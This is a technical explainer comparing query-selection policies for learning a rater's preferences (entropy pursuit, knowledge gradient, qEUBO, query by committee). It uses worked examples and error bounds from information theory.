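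When the rater compares C with B and the test is between A and C, half of the belief favours C in both pairs, and the other half favours B in the comparison and A in the test. The answer C has joint probabilities of 0.425 and 0.075 with the two possible test preferences, and the smaller one is its contribution to the error. The answer B also contributes 0.075, which gives the 0.15 in the table. If the test is instead between A and B, each of the four combinations of preferences has probability 0.25. Both joint probabilities are then 0.25 for either answer, so the error stays at 0.50.

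### The cost of the calculation

These four shares depend on both the candidate pair and the test pair, so the learner has to evaluate every combination. With 15 options there are 105 pairs. If all of them serve as both candidates and tests, one round takes 105 × 105 = 11,025 evaluations.

Entropy pursuit needs one evaluation per candidate, because a candidate's score depends only on how it splits the belief. With almost exactly the same number of evaluations, it can search all 11,026 pairs among 149 options. The gap widens as the pool grows, because the number of evaluations rises with the square of the pool size for entropy pursuit and with the fourth power for the knowledge gradient. For the 13,108 papers in the simulations by Pallone and colleagues, a full round of the knowledge gradient would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ evaluations.

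A learner can reduce computation by testing each candidate on a random sample of test pairs. Using 20 test pairs instead of 105 cuts the round above to 2,100 evaluations, but it adds noise to the scores, which could hide small differences between candidates. Larger questions require more evaluations. With 15 options there are 455 groups of three, so testing every three-way question on all 105 test pairs takes 47,775 evaluations.

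### Why the policy can stall

Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to the rater preferring A to B, and it will be tested on that pair. Its expected error is 0.10. It could query the rater on the same pair, and the answer would have the usual 15% chance of being wrong.

The rater picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, after which the learner is 98% sure of A. With probability 0.22 the rater picks B, and the learner's confidence in A falls to 61%. The learner guesses A in both cases. Its expected error is 0.78 × 0.019 + 0.22 × 0.386 = 0.10, exactly what it was before the question, so the knowledge gradient gives the question a value of zero. Entropy pursuit gives it a value of 0.150 bits.

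A second question can change the learner's guess, because its belief in B rises to 78% if the rater picks B both times. The expected error after two questions is 0.048, less than half of what it was. The next table continues the series, assuming the rater judges the pair afresh each time.

| Times asked | Expected error | Total information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
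| 2 | 0.048 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.372 |

Each question adds less information than the one before. The error falls in uneven steps instead: by nothing, then 0.052, then 0.006, then 0.020.

The difference comes from the shapes of the two measures. Before the rater answers, the average of the learner's possible updated beliefs equals its current belief, q. Misclassification error, min(q, 1 − q), is a straight line on either side of one half, so if every possible update stays on the same side, the average error doesn't change. Entropy is curved everywhere, so its average falls whenever an answer could move the belief.

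A single answer can change the learner's odds by a factor of at most 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, so it can overturn a guess only if the learner is less than 85% sure. The original knowledge gradient doesn't have this bound, because its measurements have normally distributed errors. An extreme enough reading could overturn any estimate, so a measurement has positive value while the outcome remains uncertain, though that value may be tiny. The original policy's guarantee of finding the best option in the limit therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a rater who gives one of two answers.

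The running example reaches this point after only two questions. If the rater picks A over B and then C over B, the learner is 85% sure of its guess on all three pairs. No third question lowers the expected error, even though each would provide 0.21 bits of information. A learner that stops when its score reaches zero would stop there, with an error of 0.15. If it asked the rater to compare A with B twice more, the expected error on that pair would fall to 0.061.

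A learner that keeps asking questions can still waste them. Suppose that two questions remain, and that 98% of the tests concern a pair on which the learner is 90% sure, while 2% concern an unrelated pair on which it is completely unsure. The knowledge gradient asks about the rare pair first, because this lowers the overall error by 0.007, while one question about the common pair would not lower it at all. No second question then lowers the error further. Asking both questions about the common pair would have lowered the error by 0.051.

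These cases are extreme because the tests are almost unrelated. With a linear reward and a wide range of test pairs, an answer about A and B also shifts the belief about many related pairs, and the learner will be close to undecided on some of those. The answer then changes at least a few guesses, so the score is positive. The score still does not count shifts on pairs where the guess stays the same, which may be most of them.

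### Value of information

Economists have known about this effect for decades. They define the value of information as how much it improves the expected result of a decision. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value, so its value at first shows increasing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives a geometric explanation. When there are finitely many actions worth considering, each one is best over a region of beliefs. A little information moves a belief that starts inside a region, but not out of it, so the best action stays the same. In the example above, the actions are "guess A" and "guess B", and the region for A contains every belief above one half.

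Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states of the world and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) finds conditions that produce the same effect in a general setting and discusses how hard it is to guarantee diminishing returns everywhere.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study the consequences for ranking and selection. One of their paradoxes is that an experimenter with many identical options often does better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly. The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose a learner is 90% sure about each of ten unrelated pairs and can ask ten questions, each with a 15% chance of a wrong answer. Asking once about every pair leaves the average error at 0.100, while asking twice about only five of the pairs lowers it to 0.074.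 Powell adds that the problem arises when experiments are very noisy, and a yes-or-no answer with a 15% error rate is noisy for a learner that is already fairly sure.

### Ways around a stall

Frazier and Powell propose a policy called KG(*), which scores a measurement by the highest average value per repetition that repeating it can give. For the pair on which the learner is 90% sure, asking once is worth 0, asking twice is worth 0.026 per question, and asking three or four times is worth about 0.02 per question, so the score is 0.026. In the example with the rare and common pairs, KG(*) would select the common pair first.

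The learner need not commit to both questions in advance. If the rater's first answer is "A", a second answer can't change the guess, so the learner can move on to another pair. If the first answer is "B", the learner's confidence falls to 61%, and one more question is worth asking even by the ordinary knowledge gradient. Asking the second question only after a "B" gives the same error of 0.048 with 1.22 questions on average. If the rater would repeat the first answer when asked again, the learner must use different pairs that test the same preference.

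Looking ahead at every pair of questions would be more general, since two different comparisons may be useful only in combination, but it takes much more computation. With 105 candidates, the learner would have to run the round of 11,025 evaluations for each first question and each answer to it, or 2.3 million evaluations per question asked.

A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the test pairs but replace min(q, 1 − q) with a curved function. One choice is q(1 − q), which is 0.090 when the learner is 90% sure and falls to 0.067 on average after one question. Another is the entropy of the learner's prediction on the test pair. Both reward any answer that moves the belief about a test pair, and they take as much computation per round as the knowledge gradient. They also reward raising the learner's confidence from 98% to 99%, which will rarely prevent a mistake, so neither is a perfect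 substitute for the error.

### Finding the best option instead

Many systems that ask people for comparisons don't need to predict preferences on random pairs. They need to find one option that the person likes, such as a product to recommend. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, choose questions for this purpose by their expected value of information (EVOI):

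EVOI = E[highest expected reward after the answer] − highest expected reward now.

EVOI has the same form as the original knowledge gradient, with a comparison in place of a direct measurement. Its final decision is a recommendation, so it differs from the policy that minimizes misclassification error. A learner that has to recommend one answer doesn't need to know which of two bad answers is worse, but misclassification error counts ranking them wrongly as much as any other mistake. EVOI also takes the size of the reward gap into account, whereas misclassification error counts choosing the wrong side of a near-tie as much as a serious misjudgment.

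EVOI looks expensive, because the learner must find the best recommendation after each answer to each question. Viappiani and Boutilier found a shortcut, which Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, developed for preferential Bayesian optimization, the search for a person's favourite option by means of comparisons. One of their test problems was a computer animation with five adjustable settings, where people judged which of two versions looked more like fire. The name qEUBO stands for the expected utility of the best option among the q options shown. For a pair it is

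qEUBO = E[max(r(x₁), r(x₂))],

the average, over the learner's belief, of the reward of whichever option is truly better.

In the running example, C and B have rewards of 11 and 8 under the first weight vector, 11 and 12 under the second, 10 and 12 under the third, and 9 and 8 under the fourth. Without asking anything, the best recommendation is C, with an expected reward of 10.25. The better of C and B has rewards of 11, 12, 12 and 9, so comparing them scores the average, 11. Comparing A with C also scores 11, and comparing A with B scores 10.75. This policy would therefore never start by comparing A with B, whereas the knowledge gradient would if, for example, 60% of the tests were between A and B.

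Astudillo and colleagues prove that if the rater never errs, the pair with the highest qEUBO also has the highest EVOI, so for this goal qEUBO chooses as the knowledge gradient would. After hearing the answer, the learner can always recommend the option the rater picked, so asking about a pair leads to an expected reward at least as high as its qEUBO. The expected reward can be higher if a third option turns out to be the better recommendation. But in that case the learner could have asked about the two options it would recommend after the two possible answers. That pair's qEUBO is at least as high as the expected reward from the original question, so the highest values of the two scores are equal.

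A rater's errors weaken this result only a little. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that a similar equivalence holds exactly under constant-error noise if the learner maximizes the expected reward of the option the rater actually picks, including mistaken picks, and may also offer a single option. Under Bradley–Terry noise, asking about the pair with the highest qEUBO leads to an expected reward within 0.28 of the best that a question to an error-free rater could achieve. The loss is small because the rater rarely picks the worse option when it is much worse. If the two options' rewards differ by z, the average loss is z/(1 + exp(z)), which peaks at 0.28 when z is about 1.28 and the rater errs 22% of the time. A loss of 0.28 may still matter late in the search, when the remaining options differ by less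 than that.

Like the knowledge gradient, EVOI can stall because an answer that leaves the recommendation unchanged has no value. The qEUBO score avoids this by treating the next answer as if it were correct. A 10% chance that the second option is better always raises the expected maximum, even if one noisy answer could not change the recommendation. Astudillo and colleagues prove that with qEUBO, for a finite set of options and under some technical conditions, the reward lost by recommending the wrong option falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions.

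They also compared qEUBO with a policy that maximizes information gain about which option is best. In simulations with pairwise questions and Bradley–Terry noise, qEUBO found better options than all its competitors on five of six problems. The result favours scoring questions by how much they help the final decision, but it isn't a clean test of information gain, because the information-based policy has to approximate an integral, and they warn that a poor approximation can make it perform worse.

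## What a fall in entropy implies about error

A fall in entropy is necessary for a fall in misclassification error, in the sense that a learner cannot get better at predicting a rater's preferences without learning something about the weights. Pallone and colleagues prove this by showing that an answer carries no more information about a test pair than about the weights, and then using Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error from the remaining uncertainty. The converse fails in general, because entropy can keep falling while the error stays the same. A 1997 theorem about a related policy gives extra conditions under which the converse holds.

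### From the weights to a test pair

Let t be the option the rater truly prefers in the test pair. As before, z is the true preference on the pair the learner asks about, and y is the rater's answer. The information that y carries about z and t together splits in two ways:

I(z, t; y) = I(z; y) + I(t; y | z) = I(t; y) + I(z; y | t).

Under constant-error noise the term I(t; y | z) is zero, for the same reason that I(w; y | z) was zero in the proof of Theorem 2. This leaves

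I(t; y) = I(z; y) − I(z; y | t) ≤ I(z; y) = I(w; y).

Averaged over test pairs, this is Theorem 17. (The paper also equates I(t; y) with a quantity called interaction information, which has the opposite sign under the paper's own definition. The inequality doesn't depend on it.)

The subtracted term, I(z; y | t), is the part of the answer's information that is irrelevant to the test. In the running example, comparing C with B gives 0.39 bits about the weights. All of that information is relevant if the test compares A with C, but none of it is if the test compares A with B.

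I(t; y) is still at most I(w; y) under Bradley–Terry noise. The weights determine t, so anything an answer reveals about t is also information about the weights.

### From uncertainty to a minimum error

Fano's inequality covers tests with any number of options, n. If the learner's guess is wrong with probability e, then

h(e) + e log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(t | answers).

*Quantum information theory* gives a short proof. Telling the learner whether its guess is right supplies at most h(e) bits. After that, uncertainty remains only if the guess is wrong, which happens with probability e. In that case at most n − 1 options are left, with an entropy of at most log₂(n − 1). Adding h(e) and e log₂(n − 1) gives the inequality.

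Theorem 18 uses a weaker form, which lecture notes by Xie list as a corollary. It replaces h(e) with 1, the largest value h can take, and n − 1 with n. Combined with Theorem 17, this gives a bound on the error after K answers:

E_K ≥ (H(t) − I(w; y₁, …, y_K) − 1) / log₂ n.

The step that applies Theorem 17 has its inequality sign reversed in the printed proof, but the theorem is correct. Corollary 19 then replaces the information in the answers with its upper limit, K · C, where C is the channel capacity. The resulting bound applies to every policy, including the knowledge gradient and the best possible policy.

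For a test with sixteen equally likely options and pairwise questions at a 15% error rate, the bound starts at 0.75, falls by about 0.1 with each question and drops below zero at the eighth. For a test with two options, the entropy H(t) is at most 1 bit, so the bound is useless because subtracting 1 never leaves it above zero. Pallone and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects all their simulations because every test in them has two options.

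### A bound that works for pairs

The fix is to leave Fano's inequality as it was. With two options, log₂(n − 1) is zero, so

h(e) ≥ H(t | answers).

The entropy of the error rate is at least the remaining uncertainty about the test answer. Because h is concave, this also holds for the average error over many test pairs and answers. If the test answer starts at even odds, then after K questions

h(E_K) ≥ 1 − K · C.

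With C equal to 0.390 bits, h(E) is at least 0.61 bits after one question, so the error is at least 0.15. After two questions, h(E) is at least 0.22 bits, so the error is at least about 0.035. From the third question on, the bound no longer limits the error, because three answers can carry up to 1.17 bits and the test answer contains only one.

The bound becomes loose this quickly because it allows the learner to aim every bit at a single test. In practice the learner doesn't know which test is coming. Suppose the test will be one of ten pairs on which the rater's preferences are unrelated, each at even odds. The information about the ten preferences cannot add up to more than the information about the weights, so each pair receives on average at most a tenth of it:

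h(E_K) ≥ 1 − K · C / 10.

Ten questions then leave an error of at least 0.15, and asking about each pair once achieves this minimum. Pallone and colleagues attribute the gap in their bound to the same cause, the overlap between what an answer reveals and what the possible tests require.

### A maximum error

There is also a bound in the other direction. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, show that the error of the best guess is at most half the remaining entropy of the test answer:

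e ≤ ½ H(t | answers).

The bound holds because half the entropy, h(q)/2, is never less than the error, min(q, 1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0, one half or 1, and in between the entropy curve lies above the error's straight lines. Averaging over answers and tests preserves the inequality. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also credits the bound to Baladová, and to Chu and Chueh, while *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) attributes an upper bound of this kind to Kovalevskij.

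Together the two bounds give a range for the error. If half a bit of uncertainty about the test answer remains, the error is between 0.11 and 0.25. It is 0.11 if the learner is 89% sure on every test, and 0.25 if it is certain on half of the tests and has no idea on the other half, even though the entropy is the same in both cases.

The next table applies the bounds to a learner that is given the test pair in advance and asks the rater about it every time, where the rater's errors are independent from one answer to the next.

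| Times asked | Remaining uncertainty about the test (bits) | Minimum error (Fano) | Actual error | Maximum error (Hellman–Raviv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.132 |

The second question lowers both limits but not the error, which is the stall described earlier. The stall can't last if the uncertainty about the test answer keeps falling towards zero, because the limits then force the error towards zero too.

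Both bounds weight all mistakes equally. *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao et al., 2013) shows that when some mistakes are worse than others, maximizing information can still leave a high expected loss.

### Entropy in the wrong place

The Hellman–Raviv bound concerns the entropy of the test answer, whereas entropy pursuit lowers the entropy of the weights. Theorem 17 connects the two by setting an upper limit, but no lower limit, on how much an answer reveals about the test.

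*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives an example of how far entropy and error can diverge. Its two unknown thresholds translate easily into weights. Here the weight on accuracy is fixed at 1, and the weights on brevity and politeness are unknown, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The rater's choice in a pair that trades one point of politeness against 0.5 points of accuracy shows whether the politeness weight is above 0.5. Other pairs do the same for brevity, or use a different cut-off. This assumes, for simplicity, that the rater never errs.

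The belief is then always uniform over a rectangle, with brevity along one side and politeness along the other. Cutting the rectangle in half gains one bit, whichever side the learner cuts. Suppose half of the tests concern brevity and half politeness, with cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The misclassification error is then the sum of the two sides divided by 8, or 0.25 at the start. After ten questions:

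| Questions asked | Fall in entropy (bits) | Misclassification error |
|---|---|---|
| Five on each weight | 10 | 0.008 |
| Ten on politeness | 10 | 0.125 |
| Ten on politeness, when every test is about brevity | 10 | 0.250 |

Entropy depends on the rectangle's area, whereas the error depends on its perimeter. In the last row, the learner could gain a full bit from every question forever without reducing its error. All these question sequences are optimal by the standard of Corollary 4, and information gain does not distinguish between them. Freund and colleagues say this happens because the criterion does not take the distribution of test examples into account at all.

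### Query by committee

Their remedy is to draw the questions from the same random source as the tests. The policy is called query by committee, and Seung et al. (1992), in *Query by Committee*, introduced it for simple classifiers. For comparisons, the version with a committee of two works like this:

1. Draw a random pair from the test distribution.
2. Draw two weight vectors from the current belief.
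3. If both vectors favour the same option, discard the pair and return to step 1.
4. If they disagree, ask the rater about the pair, update the belief and return to step 1.
5. Stop after a long enough run of discarded pairs.

A pair that splits the belief into shares u and 1 − u passes the filter with probability 2u(1 − u), which is highest when the shares are equal. The policy therefore favours informative questions, but only among pairs that could appear as tests. In the rectangle example, a random pair about politeness passes with probability equal to one third of the politeness side's length. As that side shrinks, more of the questions are about brevity, and if no test involves politeness, the learner never asks about it.

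The fraction of pairs the filter keeps also measures the learner's error. The filter keeps a pair when two weight vectors drawn from the belief disagree on it, and the chance of that on a random pair equals the chance that one such vector mispredicts the rater. On average, the best guess errs no more often than a randomly drawn vector, and at least half as often. A learner that discards 99 pairs in every 100 therefore has a misclassification error between 0.5% and 1% when it predicts with its best guess.

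Theorem 1 of Freund and colleagues gives conditions under which information gain is guaranteed to reduce this error. The expected gain of the next question must stay above some fixed number of bits, g, whatever the earlier answers were, and the VC dimension must be finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of pairs for which every combination of preferences is possible, and for a linear reward with d features it is d. The policy then reaches an error below ε, with high probability, after a number of questions proportional to (d + 1)/g times the logarithm of 1/ε, apart from smaller terms. Each further halving of the error takes roughly the same number of questions, so the error falls exponentially. Seung et al. found that with randomly chosen examples, the gain per answer shrinks towards zero and the error falls only as an inverse power of the number of examples.

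The proof works by counting bits. With d features, there are at most (em/d)^d possible sets of true preferences on m random pairs, where e is 2.718…, so the preferences carry at most d log₂(em/d) bits. With three features, that is about 29 bits for the first thousand pairs and 59 bits for the first million. If every question gains at least half a bit, the learner can ask on average at most 59 questions among the first thousand pairs and 119 among the first million. The gaps between questions must therefore grow. Long gaps mean that the two committee members rarely disagree, so the error is low.

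Freund and colleagues also describe a more direct rule, which is essentially the knowledge gradient. They regard query by committee as an efficient variant of it because it needs far fewer random draws. They say the direct rule would also lower the error exponentially if there were always a question that cut it by a constant factor, but such a question may not exist. In the stalls described earlier, no question cuts the error by a constant factor.

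Query by committee resembles entropy pursuit but is a different policy. *Learning from Minimum Entropy Queries in a Large Committee Machine* notes that as the committee grows, the algorithm approaches exact bisection, which gives the largest information gain. Theorem 1 covers a committee of two, which sometimes accepts an unbalanced pair. It doesn't automatically extend to a learner that always picks the most balanced pair in its pool.

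### Do rater comparisons meet the conditions?

A linear reward satisfies the requirement of a finite VC dimension. The supply of pairs is rarely a problem either, since the learner needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε, and pairs that no rater sees take little effort to produce. An imperfect initial belief does limited harm. If it understates the probability of any set of weights by at most a factor λ, the bound on random pairs grows by about λ², but the bound on questions grows only by a term proportional to log λ.

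The developer decides whether the questions and tests share a distribution. They do if the developer samples the pool at random from the pairs that the reward model will later have to rank, but not if the learner constructs pairs for an even split.

A minimum gain is harder to prove. Freund and colleagues prove one for linear rules through the origin, the kind that a linear reward produces, when the weights and the feature differences are both close to uniformly distributed in direction. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) summarizes this result as a constant lower bound on the gain. The bound is constant over the course of learning but depends heavily on the number of features, d. The proof first needs some random questions to confine the weights to a cone. In the exactly uniform case, it then guarantees 0.672 · α^(5d) bits, where α is the cosine of the cone's half-angle. For a half-angle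 of 26 degrees, this is 0.14 bits with three features and 0.003 with ten. This decline may be due more to the proof than to the policy, because in a related problem, where each question adds a random threshold, the guarantee is 0.672 bits for any number of features.

The theorem assumes answers without errors, but real raters make mistakes. Freund and colleagues leave noisy answers as an open problem. If each answer is wrong with the same fixed probability, the counting argument still holds on average. Noisy answers can't reveal more about the weights than the true preferences would, so the same cap on total information applies. However, the proof of a minimum information gain fails, because it requires a belief spread evenly over a single convex region, and a noisy answer leaves some belief on both sides of every cut.

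Bradley–Terry noise breaks the gain condition itself, because the committee ends up disagreeing mostly about near-ties, which yield almost no information.

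## Cases in which the two criteria choose different comparisons

Under constant-error noise with a 15% error rate, every balanced comparison gains 0.390 bits, but the error left on test pairs also depends on which items are compared. Most disagreements between the two policies therefore start when several comparisons are tied or nearly tied under entropy pursuit and only some of them reduce the error on test pairs. Unless the text names a source, the numbers in the cases below are worked calculations, not published results.

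### A belief that is symmetric about zero

Suppose the learner knows nothing about the rater yet. Its belief about the rater's weights on accuracy, brevity and politeness is a normal distribution with mean zero, in which the weights are independent and have equal variance. Under this belief, both answers to any comparison are equally likely, so entropy pursuit can start with any comparison.

Now suppose that 90% of test pairs differ only in accuracy and 10% differ only in brevity. The table shows what one question achieves.

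| Question | Gain (bits) | Error on accuracy tests | Error on brevity tests | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.185 |
| Brevity only | 0.390 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.465 |
| One option better on both, by equal amounts | 0.390 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The knowledge gradient asks about accuracy. Entropy pursuit may do so too, but only by luck.

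With two features, an unlucky start with brevity delays the accuracy question by one step. The accuracy comparison is then the only balanced one left, so entropy pursuit selects it next. After both questions, the error is 0.15, the same as if the learner had asked them in the other order. The knowledge gradient also selects one question about each feature for its first two, because repeating the accuracy question immediately would not change any of the learner's guesses.

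The disadvantage of entropy pursuit grows with the number of features. Suppose there are ten, and the pool contains one pair for each. Entropy pursuit selects every pair once, in an arbitrary order, before repeating any. If it breaks ties at random, the pair for accuracy comes up at question 5.5 on average, and in one run out of ten it comes last. Entropy still falls at the maximum rate throughout.

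### Three features and two known signs

A tie can also arise when the learner already knows a good deal. Suppose the rater never errs, and the learner knows that the rater values accuracy and brevity but doesn't know how much. It has no idea whether the rater likes or dislikes politeness. The learner's belief is the same normal distribution as before, restricted to weight vectors with positive weights on accuracy and brevity.

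In one possible question, the options differ only in politeness, so the answer reveals the sign of the third weight. In another, one option scores a point higher on accuracy and the other a point higher on brevity, so the answer reveals which of those two weights is larger. Both questions split the belief exactly in half and gain exactly one bit, but they leave very different errors.

| Test pairs | No question | After the politeness question | After accuracy against brevity |
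|---|---|---|---|
| Differ in one feature, each equally often | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Trade accuracy against brevity | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Differ in a random direction | 0.233 | at most 0.156 | 0.200 |

The two questions still tie on information gain when the rater makes mistakes. If the rater is wrong 15% of the time, each question provides 0.390 bits. The prediction error is then 0.05 on the single-feature tests after the politeness question, and 0.15 on the trade-off tests after the other question.

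The last row of the table is the least obvious. Only the direction of the weight vector affects preferences, so the belief can be drawn as a region on the surface of a sphere. The region starts as a segment 90 degrees wide that runs from pole to pole, like a piece of orange peel. The politeness question cuts it across the middle and leaves a triangle with sides of 90 degrees. The other question cuts it lengthwise and leaves a strip 45 degrees wide that still runs from pole to pole. The triangle and the strip have the same area, and the two beliefs have the same entropy, but the triangle is more compact.

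One way to measure compactness is by the mean cosine of the angle between two weight vectors drawn from the belief. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and its mean equals the squared length of the mean direction. Before the question, the mean cosine is 0.50. In the triangle, each of the three coordinates averages one half, so the mean cosine is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. In the strip, it is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

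With a more compact belief, the learner is uncertain about fewer test pairs. A random test pair corresponds to a random plane through the centre of the sphere, and the learner is certain of the answer if the plane misses the region. The plane misses the triangle when one option is better on all three features, which happens a quarter of the time. It always crosses the strip, because any plane through the centre separates the two poles. The rectangles in Freund and colleagues' example also had equal areas but unequal perimeters.

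The politeness question is better for two of the three kinds of test and useless for the third, so the learner needs some information about the tests to break the tie.

### Why two features leave no choice

With two features, a comparison corresponds to a line through the origin, and the learner can only choose its angle. Suppose the belief is one-sided, meaning that it lies entirely on one side of some such line, as it does after a single error-free answer. As the line rotates across the belief, the share of the belief on one side rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at exactly one angle, provided the belief has no gap in the middle. Entropy pursuit then has only one balanced comparison to choose, apart from pairs whose options differ in the same direction by a larger or smaller amount.

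With three features, the learner chooses a plane, which has two angles. Requiring an even split fixes only one of them, so a continuous family of balanced comparisons remains. Pallone and colleagues prove that a balanced comparison exists by rotating a plane until its sides swap. By the same argument, every path of directions from a feature difference to its opposite passes through an even split. With two features there are only two such paths, clockwise and anticlockwise, and for a one-sided belief both lead to the same pair with the options swapped. With three features there are infinitely many paths, each containing a balanced comparison. In general, d features leave d − 2 free angles.

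Noisy answers can also bring ties back. If the belief starts out symmetric and the rater gives two contradictory answers to the same comparison, the answers cancel and every comparison is balanced again, even with two features.

Exact ties are rare in a finite pool, but near-ties are common because information gain is nearly flat around an even split. If the splits of the 105 pairs among 15 options were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten would lie between 45/55 and 55/45, and their gains would differ by at most 1%. The choice among these ten has almost no effect on entropy but could have a large effect on prediction error.

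### Disagreements that are not ties

The two policies can also disagree when entropy pursuit clearly favours one comparison. In the earlier example with the symmetric belief and tests that are 90% about accuracy, suppose the learner already has some idea of whether the rater values accuracy. Its belief about brevity is still evenly split, so entropy pursuit always chooses the comparison about brevity.

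| Belief about accuracy | Information lost by asking about accuracy (bits) | Error after asking about accuracy | Error after asking about brevity | Reduction in error from choosing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.465 | 0.280 |
| 60/40 | 0.014 | 0.185 | 0.375 | 0.190 |
| 70/30 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.285 | 0.100 |
| 80/20 | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.010 |

Once the learner is more than about 81% sure about accuracy, the knowledge gradient also switches to brevity. In this example, the disagreement between the criteria does the most harm when the two comparisons differ least in information. This is because a comparison whose outcome the learner is very unsure about is more informative than one it can largely predict, and also more useful if the test contains similar pairs.

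### Twenty questions with noise

The same ties appeared earlier in a simpler problem. In *Twenty Questions with Noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) analyse a game in which a player looks for an unknown number, or a point in space, by asking whether it lies in a set the player chooses. The answers are noisy in a known way. They prove that always splitting the belief in the ideal proportion lowers the expected entropy as fast as possible, a result that Frazier and two other colleagues later extended to comparisons.

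The theorem allows very different policies. Jedynak and colleagues describe two for finding a number between 0 and 1. Under the bisection policy, each question is whether the number lies to the left of the median of the current belief. Under the dyadic policy, the questions are about the binary digits of the number, in order. At a 15% error rate, both policies gain 0.390 bits per question on average. The gain varies less under the dyadic policy, because the entropy of the belief falls by exactly 0.390 bits after every answer.

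Now suppose the player wants a good estimate of the number, and measures it by squared error. Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, point out that the leading digits matter far more for this purpose than the later ones, even though information gain treats them alike. Variani, Lahouel and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization*, give the formula for questions about digits:

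expected squared error = Σ 4⁻ᵏ × (expected variance of digit k),

where k runs over the digits. A digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, so the error starts at 0.0833. One answer with a 15% chance of being wrong lowers the variance of its digit to 0.1275. Asking for the first digit therefore lowers the squared error by 0.0306, or 37%. Asking for the tenth lowers it by 0.0000001. The ratio between the two is 4⁹, about 262,000, and both questions gain 0.390 bits.

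The dyadic policy chooses the right digit to query first but never queries it again. Chung and colleagues note that the policy's error doesn't go to zero because it can't recover from a wrong answer. When 15% of answers are wrong, the formula gives a limit of 0.0425, about half the starting error, even though the entropy keeps falling indefinitely.

Bisection avoids this problem. Chung and colleagues prove that, among all questions that split the belief evenly, asking about the median gives the largest expected fall in squared error from a single answer. Their proof turns on the average value of the number on each side of the question. Let D be the distance between these two averages. For a balanced question with error rate ε,

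expected fall in squared error = ((1 − 2ε)D / 2)².

Splitting at the median puts all the low values on one side and all the high values on the other, which makes D as large as possible. For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is then one half, and the formula gives the 0.0306 found above. Splitting on the tenth digit interleaves the two sides so finely that D is less than a thousandth.

The formula also works for weight vectors if D is the distance between the average weight vectors on the two sides. In the case with two known signs, the average directions are 1 apart for the politeness question and 0.59 apart for the question of accuracy against brevity. If answers are error-free, the politeness question reduces the squared error in the direction by 0.25, and the accuracy question reduces it by 0.09. The mean cosine rises by the same amounts, from 0.50 to 0.75 for politeness and to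 0.59 for accuracy against brevity.

A comparison divides the space of weights with a single plane, so it can't test a late digit, such as the tenth, which would require many separate intervals. If each question in the number game could make only one cut, the only balanced question would be the one that cuts at the median, much as there is only one balanced comparison when the reward has two features. The twenty-questions example therefore exaggerates how bad a tie can be for a linear reward with few features.

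The problem returns when there are several unknowns. Jedynak and colleagues warn that, as in the rectangle example, the joint entropy can keep falling while one of two coordinates stays unknown. They propose instead to lower the larger of the two coordinates' entropies. Their policy picks a coordinate at random for each question, favoring the one with noisier answers, and then uses the dyadic policy on it. They prove that this lowers the larger entropy at the best possible rate in the long run. When both coordinates are equally noisy, the policy also remains optimal for lowering the joint entropy. At a 15% error rate, each coordinate then loses 0.195 bits per question on average, and the total is still 0.390. Spreading the questions loses no information in this case, because the policy only chooses between equally informative questions.

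Variani and colleagues study players who must fix all their questions in advance, and in this setting the two criteria disagree on more than how to break ties. In one simulation, the player could spread ten questions over the first three digits, and the answers were right 90% of the time for one digit value and 80% for the other. In the best of the 66 possible plans, the player asked for the first digit six times, the second three times and the third once. Each repeat of a question gives the player less information, but repetition makes an error in the most important digit less likely. A player who can adapt can avoid this loss of information. Chung and colleagues report that the error of such repetition plans falls exponentially only in the square root of the number of questions, while the error of a method closely related to bisection falls exponentially in the number itself.

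### When both greedy scores fail

In the cases so far, one criterion missed a difference that the other could detect. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, construct examples in which greedy policies based on information and on error are both far from optimal. In their setting, a finite list of candidates is divided into classes, and the learner only has to identify the class that contains the right candidate. For example, a class might contain every weight vector that gives the same prediction on a test pair. They measure a policy by the number of questions it needs to identify the class with certainty.

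Their simpler example also involves a tie. One of n equally likely candidates forms a class of its own, and the others form a second class. For each candidate, the pool has one error-free question that reveals whether that candidate is the right one. All n questions provide the same information about the candidates, but the question about the lone candidate immediately reveals the right class. A greedy learner that breaks ties badly needs about n/2 questions on average.

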